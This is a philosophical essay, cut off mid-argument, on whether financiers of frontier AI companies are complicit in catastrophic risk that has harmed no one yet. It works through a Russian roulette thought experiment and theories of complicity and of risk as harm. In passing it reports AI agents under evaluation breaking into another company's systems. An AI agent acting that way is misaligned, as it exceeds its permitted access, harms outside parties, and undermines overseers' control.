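# Complicity in catastrophic risk before any harm has occurred

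## What does it mean to be complicit in a risk that has harmed no one?

Complicity is moral responsibility for being involved in a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery, and a clerk who knowingly stamps false papers is complicit in a fraud. In textbook examples, the harm has already happened by the time anyone asks who helped. Catastrophic risks, meaning chances of death or ruin on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction, fit this pattern badly. There is no victim to identify until the catastrophe happens, and afterwards there may be nobody left to ask who was responsible. This problem now arises for those who finance frontier AI companies (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), since critics accuse these companies of risking everyone's lives.

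Suppose Shooter puts one round in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Target, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. Shooter never does it again, and Target never learns of it. Lender supplied the revolver for a fee, knowing what Shooter meant to do with it.

Bowen (2022) tells this story in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* with only Shooter and Target. Lender is added here. In Bowen's version the two are housemates, and he allows that Target might hear what happened the next morning, become frightened, and buy a lock or move out. All of that would be harm, but it would come from finding out. If Target never finds out, only the danger itself is left.

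Bowen thinks everyone should agree that what Shooter does matters morally, and most people would probably add that Lender is mixed up in it. It is harder to say what exactly Lender is mixed up in:

1. Complicity needs a wrong by someone else. Lender cannot be an accomplice to nothing.
2. People usually identify wrongs by the harm they do: a killing by the death, a theft by the loss.
3. Here there is no harm. Target wakes up exactly as well off as if Shooter had stayed in bed.

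Bowen lists some of the ways moral and legal theories rely on harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. On many theories of rights, a right's weight depends on how much harm its holder would suffer if others ignored it. Most accounts of self-defence allow a defender to do harm only in proportion to the harm averted. Without any harm, it is awkward to explain why a bystander may break Shooter's wrist to stop her, or why Target's right against being a roulette target is weightier than her right not to have her slippers borrowed.

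There are three ways out.

- The risk is itself the wrong. Shooter wrongs Target by exposing her to a one-in-six chance of death, whatever the chamber turns out to hold, and Lender is complicit in that.
- Lender commits a separate wrong. Arming a person who is about to play roulette with a sleeper is wrong on its own account, and Lender answers for that alone.
- Nobody is complicit until someone is hurt. Shooter and Lender may both be appalling people, but there is nothing yet for Lender to be an accomplice to.

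Each answer has a problem. Anyone who says that the risk itself is the wrong must explain how danger can wrong a person whom it leaves no worse off. Saying that Lender commits a separate wrong only postpones this problem, because it is hard to explain why handing over a revolver is so bad without mentioning what Shooter does with it. And if there is no complicity until someone is injured, then whether Lender is an accomplice depends on where the cylinder happened to stop, which Lender did not control. Philosophers call this outcome luck, meaning luck in how one's action turns out.

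### The concepts the case relies on

Shooter is the principal, the person who commits the main wrong, if there is one. Lender is a secondary agent, someone who helps, encourages or joins in. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, treat complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. If a second housemate had taken turns with the trigger, she and Shooter would be co-principals, each fully responsible for the whole. A neighbour who hears the story years later and forgives it has contributed nothing, so on their view the neighbour is less than complicit. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, draws a similar line between principals and accomplices. He argues that both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through principals. Not every theorist requires a causal contribution,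 but Lender made one, so that dispute does not affect this case.

Harm and wrong occur without each other more often than the puzzle suggests. Bowen uses a standard definition on which an event harms a person if and only if she is worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. The definition is morally neutral, so a falling tree can harm someone, and a woman who justifiably fights off an attacker can harm him without wronging him. Bowen thinks Shooter does the reverse, violating Target's rights without harming her. Other philosophers reply that exposure to danger is itself a harm, which would remove the puzzle's last step.

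Shooter's act imposes what philosophers, following Judith Jarvis Thomson, call a pure risk, meaning one that never turns into harm and causes no fear or disruption. If the click of the hammer had woken Target, the risk would not have been pure. The risk is also evidence-relative, because one in six was the chance of killing Target given the evidence Shooter had when she pulled the trigger. Once the cylinder had stopped, the chamber under the hammer was empty, and anyone able to see inside would have put the chance of a shot at zero, but Shooter could not see inside.

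An act is pro tanto wrong when there is a real moral objection to it, which stronger reasons may outweigh. It is wrong all things considered when nothing outweighs the objection. Gardner's example is a captive whose kidnappers will torture a hundred innocent people unless he tortures one. Gardner argues that the captive would be justified in doing it. He adds that a similar story can be invented for any wrong, so any wrong could in principle be justified, though he grants that the argument needs much more defence. The torture would still be a wrong, and the captive would still have to answer for it. Lepora and Goodin (2015) treat complicity the same way in the book that their article condenses. They hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if some greater good depends on it. An aid agency that pays a militia at a roadblock to get medicine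 through might be an example. Calling a financier complicit therefore does not imply that the financier should have withheld the money.

Recklessness is consciously taking an unjustified risk with other people's interests. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend to save a minute is reckless, even though he would be horrified to hit anyone. Shooter is also reckless, even if she doesn't want Target dead, because she knows she might kill her and has no good reason to take the risk. Knowingly taking a risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. Surgeons knowingly take risks of death greater than one in six with desperately ill patients, but we don't call them reckless if the patient agreed and had more to gain than to lose.

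### From the revolver to the AI company

In the AI version of the case, the company is Shooter, the public is Target, and the financier is Lender. A financier is anyone who supplies the company with capital, including its first backers, lenders, corporate partners and buyers of new shares. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused governments of allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). Russell also said he believed that the chief executives of the main companies would each like to disarm, but that investors would oust any who did so alone. If he is right, the financier supplies the gun and would also replace a Shooter who put it down. The financier could not easily plead ignorance either, because the companies themselves admit their products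 pose catastrophic risks, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in his speech at the UN Security Council (2026).

The analogy is imperfect in several ways, some of which favour the companies. One is that an AI catastrophe that killed the public would also kill the company's engineers and shareholders, so Shooter is in the line of fire along with Target. This counts against a picture of callous people dumping danger on others, although being willing to risk one's own life does not give one permission to risk someone else's.

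Shooter also gains nothing by pulling the trigger except a thrill, whereas AI companies expect to do a great deal of good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the roulette analogy for this reason. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing and disease. His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if all goes well. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Even if superintelligence would give people only 60 more years instead of 40, launching it would raise life expectancy at any risk below one third. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist,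 but agrees that one should weigh the gains along with the dangers. These calculations cover only existing people, so they leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent. They also don't address who may decide to take the risk. A heart patient consents to surgery, but Target was asleep and could not consent.

The odds of a catastrophe from AI can't be counted like the chambers of a revolver. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction from advanced AI, and 10% on one version of the question. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies greatly, and ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes in its account that some experts call the prospect implausible.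 A financier who agrees with these sceptics doesn't believe that he has contributed to a catastrophic risk.

Finally, Shooter has already pulled the trigger, but the AI companies may not have. Perhaps today's models could not cause a catastrophe even if something went wrong, and the dangerous step is training or releasing some later system. In that case the companies are still buying or loading the revolver. There may also never be a single moment that counts as pulling the trigger. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence might arrive through a continuous series of small advances and deployments, and he uses a single launch date only to keep his model simple.

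In the case of AI, "no harm" means that no catastrophe has occurred. Smaller harms are common. The AI Incident Database, a public register, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Atherton (2026) counted another 148 entries between May and July 2026, though some concern older events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), takes the breach as evidence that control of such agents is already unreliable, and associates the graver dangers with more capable future agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax. Whether a financier shares the blame for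 such a break-in is an ordinary question about complicity, because the break-in has already happened and has a victim. The puzzle is what complicity means when the catastrophe has not happened.

### Busby on complicity in a risk

Risk analysts have seldom asked who is complicit in a risk. Jerry Busby, a management scientist at Lancaster University, takes up the question in *Analyzing Complicity in Risk* (2008). He starts from the anthropologist Mary Douglas's observation that some risks make people angry where one would expect them to be afraid. Angry people regard the imposition of the risk as wrongful as well as dangerous, and Busby argues that it then makes sense to call involvement in producing the risk complicity. This doesn't require an accident, so Busby in effect adopts the solution that treats the risk itself as the wrong. But his test is whether somebody sees the risk as wrongful,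 and people can be angry about risks that wrong no one. His account therefore makes the phrase "complicit in a risk" intelligible without settling whether Shooter has in fact wronged Target.

Busby's framework has five grounds for complicity, in roughly descending order of strength: causing the risk, choosing to run it, consenting to it, benefiting from the activity behind it, and merely participating in the group or society that produces it. Knowledge strengthens most of these grounds, and wilful ignorance is a poor excuse. One of his examples resembles Lender. A man supplied a handgun and ammunition to the killers in the 1999 Columbine school shooting, apparently without knowing their plans, and the courts convicted him only under a narrow Colorado law on selling guns to minors. Busby finds it very hard to believe that the man was morally innocent of the murders, because it takes little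 imagination to foresee what someone might do with a gun.

But Busby built the framework chiefly to examine the people who bear a risk. He wanted to know how much others should spend on protecting them or, as he puts it, "how high a horse you can get upon when demanding protection". His worked example uses a risk assessment of passenger boats, done for a national maritime regulator, that covered 47 hazards. Busby set aside hazards to which passengers contribute little, such as low-flying aircraft, and asked what passengers contribute to the rest. Ignoring the crew's instructions in a crush or bringing flammable materials aboard rates as high complicity, while simply enjoying the trip rates as low. He meant the framework to prompt reflection, and says explicitly that it is not a tool for censure.

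Only part of the framework therefore applies to Lender. Lender caused the risk and took a fee for it, but choice and consent, as Busby uses them, are about accepting a danger to oneself, and Lender was in no danger. The framework also covers people whom the revolver case leaves out. A member of the public who uses a chatbot benefits from the industry that endangers her, so on Busby's account she has some weak share in the risk, unlike the sleeping Target. Busby admits that the idea can stretch too far. His table counts a passenger's disability as a causal contribution to some hazards, and he concedes that certain entries are hard to read as wrongdoing.

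He also notices that his analysis conflates being complicit in a risk with being at risk of becoming complicit. A passenger who boards a boat knowing the obvious dangers is weakly complicit in a risk, whereas one who might get drunk next week and cause a collision is not yet complicit in anything. Lender is complicit in a risk because Shooter has already pulled the trigger. A financier who buys shares in an AI company today may be in either position, depending on whether the company is already endangering people or will only do so with some later model.

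## Must there be a principal wrong before anyone can be complicit?

Most philosophers accept the first step of the puzzle about Lender, that complicity requires a wrong by someone else. They treat complicity as a derivative wrong, one that depends on the other person's, and argue mostly about what must connect the two. They say less about what the other person's wrong must consist in, so readers usually have to infer it from their definitions and examples. On each account, what must Shooter have done, and does it matter that she didn't hurt anyone?

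### Why complicity is usually derivative

It is hard to say what was wrong with Lender's sale without mentioning Shooter. Lepora and Goodin illustrate why in *On complicity and compromise*. In their example, you give Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill someone. You intended only to hand over a match, but they argue that Sam's intentions "bleed into your own" so long as you knew about them.

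Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, distinguishes derivative from vicarious responsibility. A commanding officer may be vicariously responsible for what her soldiers do simply because she commands them, even if she did nothing wrong. An accomplice's responsibility is derivative, because she answers for her own intentional contribution to another person's wrong.

Bazargan-Forward doubts that most cases need a special category, though. Suppose a man asks a friend to kill his enemy, thinking there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it, and the friend does. Another man builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time, and it works. According to Bazargan-Forward, both men are responsible on the same basis, because each culpably caused a death, and it doesn't matter that one of them did so through another person. Kaiserman defends a similar view about criminal law, on which the only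 way to be guilty of a crime is to commit it. People who now count as accomplices would instead be guilty of their own crime of contributing to the harm.

Neither proposal solves the puzzle about Lender, because the friend and the machine both killed somebody. If the friend's gun had been empty, nobody would have died, and nobody can commit a crime of contributing to a harm that did not occur. Bazargan-Forward gives a more promising example, in which a woman supplies the gun for an armed robbery and is liable because she culpably risked causing a robbery. But this only moves the question from Shooter to Lender, because we must still ask whether it is wrong to create a risk that comes to nothing.

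### Three readings of "principal wrong"

"Complicity needs a principal wrong" can mean at least three things.

- Completed harm: the principal must have hurt somebody.
- Completed wrong: the principal must have done something wrong, whether or not it hurt anybody.
- Attempted or planned wrong: it is enough that the principal tried to do something wrong, or meant to.

*Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) discusses some cases that separate these readings. They are variations on the story of Tally, an Alabama judge whose brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, were trying to kill a man named Ross. Tally wired a telegraph operator not to deliver a message that would have warned Ross.

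Suppose that Tally's wire gets through and the Skeltons kill Ross. The killing is a principal wrong on any reading of the term. If the wire gets through but the Skelton who shoots at Ross misses, no one is injured, but shooting at a man is clearly wrong. If a break in the line stops the wire and Ross leaves town before the Skeltons can find him, there is only a plan.

Anyone who thinks attempted murder is wrong in its own right will count the missed shot as a completed wrong. For them, the planned-wrong reading makes a difference only when the principal never attempts the planned wrong, and sometimes not even then. According to Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lepora and Goodin locate the distinctive wrong of conspiracy in the agreement itself, so conspirators have already done that wrong before they carry out any of their plan.

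Unlike the Skeltons, who wanted Ross dead and failed to kill him, Shooter didn't need Target to die, so her act was not a failed attempt at murder. She set out to play Russian roulette on Target while she slept, and she did. Her plans included no further wrong for Lender to be complicit in. If Lender is complicit in anything, it must be in what Shooter actually did, so that act must have been wrong even though the chamber was empty.

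### Gardner: making a difference through the principal

Gardner thinks wrongs can't come into the world through people who make no difference to them. On his account, an accomplice is someone whose action results in the principal committing the wrong. He starts from Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous man may have to let the lie come into the world but should not let it come through him, which seems to suggest that a wrong could come through someone who makes no difference to it.

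Gardner (2008) argues in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* that complicity always has a result, but that this result is only that the principal does wrong, which need not involve harm. Some wrongs consist in bringing about a result, as murder requires a death and wounding requires a wound. Others, including Gardner's examples of threatening, attacking and conspiring, have no result beyond the act itself. Somebody who helps to deliver a threat can be complicit in it even if the recipient doesn't take it seriously.

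So Gardner thinks complicity requires a completed wrong, but not a completed harm. A failed attempt to help may be wrongful, he says, but it is no more complicity than attempted murder is murder. By the same reasoning, if Shooter had bought the revolver and never used it, Lender would not be complicit, having only tried to help with a wrong that nobody committed.

Gardner also raises the question of who endangers Target. He argues that a man who hires a hitman causes a death but does not kill anyone, because one cannot kill through another killer. Both men, however, act with fatal consequences. Gardner doesn't say whether endangering somebody is like killing or like acting with fatal consequences. If it is like killing, only Shooter endangers Target, and Lender is an accomplice. If it just means acting in a way that puts a person in danger, Lender also endangers Target by selling the gun.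 Lender would then be a principal in one wrong and an accomplice in another, which Gardner calls "double trouble" and thinks does happen. Two of the solutions to the original puzzle, that Shooter's risk-taking is the wrong and that Lender commits a separate one, could therefore both be right.

Lender might protest that Shooter could have bought a revolver anywhere. Gardner discusses this as the arms dealer's defence and explains why most people find it lame. A dealer has to justify his own sales. Even if a competitor would otherwise have made them, he can appeal to that only if he sold the arms to keep the competitor from selling them, which isn't why arms dealers sell arms. Lender sold the revolver for a fee, and so can't justify the sale by pointing to the wrong Shooter would otherwise have committed with someone else's revolver.

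Kutz doubts that this is a causal contribution. If you give a murderer a red shirt in place of his green one, you have also replaced one possible murder with another, but the shirt has no bearing on the killing. Gardner blames such doubts on a poor theory of causation, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. He thinks a better theory would count effective help as a causal contribution, even if the principal could have managed without it.

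### Kutz: joining in

Kutz's own account depends on what the accomplice intends. In an earlier book he discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden. Each made little or no difference to the outcome, but they felt accountable for what they had done together. Kutz concludes that we are accountable for what others do when we "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause" (quoted by Lawford-Smith). People participate in this sense when they act with the intention of doing their part in a collective end.

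The "or" in that principle means that a completed wrong is enough, even if it causes no harm. Kutz made this point in 2007, noting that principals can be guilty of attempts and of regulatory offences that hurt nobody.

But Kutz then argues that even that isn't necessary. Tally does the same thing whether or not his wire gets through, and whether or not the Skeltons ever find Ross. Since only luck separates these cases, Kutz sees no principled reason to let Tally off in any of them. He is writing mainly about criminal liability, but he thinks his case against requiring causation is even stronger for moral responsibility. He also admits a problem. If the Skeltons commit no crime, Tally's guilt can't derive from theirs, and holding him liable looks more like controlling future risks than responding to a past wrong. Some people will think this goes too far, but Kutz doesn't find that obvious.

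It isn't clear that Kutz's principle covers Lender, who wanted a fee and may have had no interest in the game. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz on this point. They think one can contribute to a wrong without participating in it, just as a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop or taking part in what it does. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, keeps Kutz's framework but extends it to people who participate knowingly, and he blames them whether or not their contribution has any effect. This extension comes closer to covering Lender, but it leaves open whether a sale counts as participating.

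Lawford-Smith makes the opposite objection, that Kutz's principle holds too many people responsible. In her example, Manu overhears that his workmates want to play rugby in the park, and he clears the pitch for them by shouting at some picnickers, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. As she reads Kutz, people with a shared end are responsible for one another's actions, so the workmates would be accountable for what Manu did, which is hard to believe.

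### Lepora and Goodin: knowing contribution

Lepora and Goodin require less for complicity than Kutz does. In *On complicity and compromise*, a person is complicit if she contributes to another's wrongful act voluntarily and not by accident, and knows both that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. Culpable ignorance of either fact counts the same as knowledge. She need not share the principal's purpose, although sharing it makes her complicity worse.

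A small change to the story shows how this account differs from the others. Suppose Shooter already owned a revolver and carried Lender's only as a spare, which she never needed. For Gardner, Lender has probably failed to help, unless having a spare emboldened Shooter. Kutz would find Lender complicit if Lender meant to assist, because the help could have made a difference. Lepora and Goodin would also find Lender complicit, because they count a contribution as potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some likely enough turn of events. Their example is a back-up assassin who would have fired if the first assassin's gun had jammed. These answers differ because of what Lender did, and none depends on Target having survived.

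Lepora and Goodin also want to measure complicity. They make the pro tanto blameworthiness of a complicit act a function of the badness of the principal wrongdoing, the secondary agent's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and how far the secondary agent shares the principal's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives the function as:

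CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is complicit blameworthiness. The factors are as follows.

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the principal's wrong is. It does not measure how blameworthy the principal is. If Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening Jim's wife, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame.
- RF, the responsibility factor, combines voluntariness, knowledge of contributing and knowledge that the principal's act is wrong. If any of the three is missing, RF is zero and so is CB. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless.
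- CF, the contribution factor, combines six things: how central the contribution was to the wrong, how close it came in the causal chain, whether the contributor could reverse it, its timing, the contributor's role in planning, and how far the contributor and the principal responded to each other.
- SP, or shared purpose, depends on how much of the principal's purpose the secondary agent shares, how strongly, and how far it guides what she does.

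A contribution's centrality is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by their probability, in which the contribution would be essential. If Shooter had ten equally likely ways of playing her game and needed Lender's revolver for eight of them, the centrality of the sale would be 0.8.

The values below are invented and range from 0 to 1. Lender sold the gun freely and knew what Shooter meant to do, so RF is 1. The contribution was large, so CF is 0.8. Lender sold it for the money but found the idea of the game slightly amusing, so SP is 0.1.

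| | No badness, because nobody came to harm | Some badness, because risking is bad in itself |
|---|---|---|
| BF | 0 | 0.25 |
| RF × BF × CF | 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| RF × SP | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| CB | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When badness is zero, a contribution of any size adds nothing to the blame score. Only shared purpose counts, so Lender's blame comes entirely from having been amused. A Lender who armed Shooter for the fee and felt nothing about it would score zero. If badness were 0.25, the same Lender would score 0.2.

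Even the 0.1 on the left is doubtful. RF includes knowledge that the principal's act is wrong, and nobody can know something that isn't true. If Shooter did nothing wrong because nobody came to harm, Lender can't have known that Shooter did wrong. RF is then zero, and so are the shared-purpose term and everything else. The term could be kept only by saying that Shooter's act was wrong but not bad to any degree, which is a strange view of firing at someone's head.

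The figure of 0.25 is not special. Someone who thinks of a risk as a fraction of the harm might score a killing at 1 and Shooter's act at one sixth, or about 0.17, which would give Lender a total of about 0.23. Someone who thinks the exposure is an affront in itself might score it higher. Any positive score for Shooter's act will make Lender's contribution count again.

*On complicity and compromise* gives more support to a positive value for badness than to zero. It says we should judge a contribution by what the contributor could have expected at the time, whether or not the wrong occurred. Lepora and Goodin argue that morality is supposed to guide action, and people have to act before they know the outcome. When Lender sold the revolver, nobody could have known where the cylinder would stop. Setting the badness at zero because the chamber was empty would rely on the kind of hindsight they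 reject.

One of Lepora and Goodin's examples seems to point the other way. A scientist sells a component for an atomic bomb to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. In their chapter on the Rwandan refugee camps, Lepora and Goodin say that the sale to the second government is worse. This fits their forward-looking method if the scientist could tell beforehand what each government would do. If the two governments looked the same to the scientist, the sales ought to be equally bad by that method.

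It is therefore not quite clear which reading of "principal wrong" Lepora and Goodin need. Their definition of complicity requires a completed wrong and doesn't mention harm. But a method that grades help without considering whether the wrong occurred applies equally to help with a wrong that someone only planned. Perhaps the best way to combine these is to call someone complicit only if the wrong was completed, and to judge how bad it was to help by the expected wrong. Lender qualifies as complicit either way if what Shooter did was wrong.

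### What is left without a principal wrong

Kutz would go further and not require the principal to have done wrong. The worry is that complicity would then amount to having bad intentions or keeping bad company.

In the version where Tally's telegram never arrives and the Skeltons never find Ross, Tally still wanted Ross dead and tried to send the telegram. He can be held responsible for that attempt by itself. Calling him complicit as well adds nothing unless there is something for him to be complicit in, and so far the Skeltons have only looked for Ross, who has left town.

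Siding with the Skeltons does not seem enough to make Tally guilty, since many people associate with wrongdoers without contributing to what they do. Lepora and Goodin call habitually spending time with wrongdoers "consorting", and regard it as a relative of complicity that doesn't normally involve any causal contribution. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, requires an accomplice to perform a contributing action, and distinguishes people who are responsible for the outcome from those whom another's wrongdoing merely taints. Gardner allows that associating with wrongdoers might be wrong, but only as a wrong that one commits as a principal.

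Kutz's argument from luck does not really answer this. It may show that Tally is equally to blame in every version of the story, but people can be equally to blame for different things. Someone who shoots to kill and misses may be as bad as a murderer, but he hasn't murdered anyone. Likewise, Tally may deserve as much blame for trying to help as he would for helping, without being an accomplice to a crime that never took place. Few writers have treated complicity itself as an inchoate wrong, complete whether or not the principal acts. Yeager (1996) found only three short articles recommending this in the English law journals of the previous quarter-century.

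Explaining Lender's complicity doesn't require so radical a theory. If it is wrong to expose a sleeping woman to a one-in-six chance of death, then Shooter completed a wrong when the hammer fell, just as someone who makes a threat completes a wrong by uttering it. Shooter was the principal, and Lender's revolver helped her commit that wrong. We can therefore keep the requirement of a principal wrong, which here is endangering Target rather than killing her.

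This also resolves the worries about intention and association. Lender might have disliked the plan and hoped that the gun would jam, but would still have armed Shooter knowing what she was going to do. They also didn't need to be friends, and could have met only once, across a shop counter.

The solution has limits. Suppose Shooter takes the revolver home but decides not to play roulette. Selling it to her was still reckless, but Lender is not an accomplice, because the game never took place. The same would be true of people who finance a company that has not yet done anything dangerous. If Shooter does pull the trigger, Lender becomes complicit only in endangering Target. How serious that is depends on how badly it wrongs a person to endanger her without harming her, and some philosophers think it doesn't wrong her at all.

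## Can exposing people to danger wrong them if the harm never comes?

Lender is an accomplice only if Shooter did something wrong. Nearly everyone who writes about pure risk thinks that she did, but they disagree about why. Some think she wronged Target, while others think she acted wrongly without necessarily wronging anyone in particular, as someone might by destroying a prehistoric cave painting that nobody owns. At least one legal philosopher apparently has to say that Shooter only showed a fault in herself. Lender could have helped with either kind of wrongdoing, but it is hard to see how anyone could be an accomplice to another person's faults.

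### Is the risk itself a harm?

The quickest way to solve the puzzle would be to deny that Target escaped unharmed. Philosophers who do so usually adopt Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. These include what he called welfare interests, such as health and bodily integrity, which people need whatever else they want out of life. Shooter did not injure Target's body, so if she harmed Target, she must have set back some other interest.

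Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we prefer not to face a chance of injury, and on her account someone who thwarts that preference leaves us worse off. Target was asleep, but she would surely have objected to the risk if asked, so on this account Shooter harmed her.

Bowen replies that this is wrong about why Target would object. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. If it snows but he never goes, the snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Similarly, Target wants to be safe from bullets because she doesn't want to be shot in the head, and she wasn't shot.

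Perhaps some people mind being at risk for its own sake. Bowen doesn't rule this out but finds it odd, because such a person would still mind the risk of an injury even if generous compensation had made her indifferent to the injury itself. But this unusual preference wouldn't help much, because Roulette would then harm only the people who had it, not those who simply don't want to die, and nobody thinks Shooter needed to find out which sort of person Target was.

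Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when a risk would harm the person exposed to it. He imagines that Beth has connected a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun points at Adam, who doesn't notice, and it will fire if ball 13 comes out. Adam faces no risk before Beth turns the machine on, and none after a ball has dropped, because the outcome is then settled. If the risk harms him, it must do so while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor works out that ball 13 will stay inside. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction wouldn't pay anything to remove the risk, which is strange if the risk is harming him.

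Rowe concludes that a chance of injury cannot by itself interfere with anyone's interests. He assumes there can be real chances even in a world where everything is predictable in principle. Someone who denied this could resist his argument, though Rowe thinks his opponents assume it too.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that exposing people to risk takes away some of their options, even if no harm follows. A trap on a footpath does this even if nobody steps in it, because the path is no longer safe to use. Similarly, if a bullet whizzes past your head without your noticing, there was a moment when you could not safely have stepped to the left, whether or not you wanted to. Oberdiek counts this as a loss because he agrees with Joseph Raz that people lead autonomous lives only if they have enough worthwhile options to choose from.

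Bowen asks which option Shooter took from Target, who was asleep and not about to step anywhere. It can't be the choices she would make the next day, since she woke up with all of them. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of one of Oberdiek's articles raises the same difficulty with a victim sitting at the dinner table. Once the gun's hammer has clicked on an empty chamber, the diner has the same options as before.

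Oberdiek's account also seems to get some comparisons wrong. In a 2018 Jotwell review of the book *Imposing Risk*, Kenneth Simons compares a gun that will kill you only if you sit still with a contraption that will kill you only if you move. The contraption closes off far more of your options. But if you were planning to stay in your chair, the gun is much more dangerous, and Simons thinks that firing it interferes with your rights more seriously. He also mentions a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of the patient's choices riskier than the others.

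Some victims also have no autonomy to lose. Bowen mentions babies and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease, and playing Russian roulette on them is obviously wrong. Oberdiek's defenders could retreat to saying that closing off options is one of several objections to risk, as a comment published with the first Jotwell review allows. That objection is plausible for traps and drunk drivers, but it doesn't explain how Shooter wronged Target.

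Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, agrees that lost options are irrelevant in such cases. Someone who learned that a gunman had narrowly missed her would be outraged that he had tried to kill her, and would think little about the step she could not safely have taken. On Placani's account, making someone a target denies her equal moral standing. Everyone has an interest in dignity, and the gunman sets back his victim's interest as soon as he fires, even if she is in a coma.

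Placani's argument fits the gunman better than it fits Shooter. She limits it to people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen, but Shooter wanted a game and didn't need Target to die. She allows that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but leaves open which of them do. An AI company that would much rather nobody died is even further from the cases she discusses.

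Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, denies that endangering people harms them. On his view, you harm me only if you set back one of my core interests, such as life or health. My interest in not being endangered isn't a core interest, because I have it only because I have an interest in staying alive and healthy. Placani replies that Perry simply assumes that endangering a person sets back no core interest, and that Perry himself counts dignity as a core interest.

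Rowe's objection to Placani is harder to answer. Suppose Beth points a revolver at Adam, thinking it holds a bullet when it holds a blank. She shows as much contempt for Adam as she would have with a real bullet, so any injury to his dignity comes from how she treated him and not from a chance of death. Bowen adds that Placani has the explanation backwards. Playing roulette on people is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain why we owe it to them.

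Counting risk as a harm also makes it hard to add up the total harm when the risked outcome occurs. Bowen imagines someone who exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance of the same electrocution. If the electrocution is a harm of 100, the risks are, crudely, harms of 50 and 25. If both people then get the shock, the person at greater risk has apparently suffered a total harm of 150 and the other 125, although the shocks were identical. Finkelstein and Placani answer that the harm of the shock absorbs the earlier harm of the risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed, which becomes part of the plant.

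| | Person at 50% risk | Person at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 50 | 25 |
| Shock, adding the two harms | 150 | 125 |
| Shock, absorbing the risk | 100 | 100 |
| What the shock adds, absorbing the risk | 50 | 75 |

Bowen's reply, shown in the bottom row, is that absorption makes the totals equal only by treating the same shock as less damaging to the person who was more likely to get it.

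Maheshwari (2021) concludes in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* that risk harms people only through effects such as distress, and so only in a narrow range of cases. People who lie awake worrying about AI may have suffered this kind of harm, though the risk is then no longer pure. Target was asleep when Shooter put her at risk, so she felt no distress. If one of the harm accounts were right, Shooter would have wronged Target in the most familiar way, by harming her, and there would have been no puzzle. These accounts look like the weakest basis for saying that Shooter wronged Target.

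### Rights and the toaster problem

A person can wrong someone without harming them. If Shooter had borrowed Target's slippers without asking and returned them before morning, she would have infringed Target's rights without harming her. Perhaps people also have a right not to be exposed to danger by others.

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) lists some signs that playing Russian roulette on someone infringes a right. No amount of fun for the player could justify it. A bystander may use force, even extreme force, to prevent it, and the state may punish it. The simplest explanation is what Smith calls the Risk Thesis, that we have a right that others not expose us to any risk of harm. David McCarthy defended this thesis in a 1997 article. Judith Jarvis Thomson had considered rights of this sort in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) and decided that we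 don't have them, although Bowen notes that she saw their appeal.

However, almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk. When you make toast, there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire and kill your neighbour. If your neighbour has a right against every risk, you infringe it by making toast.

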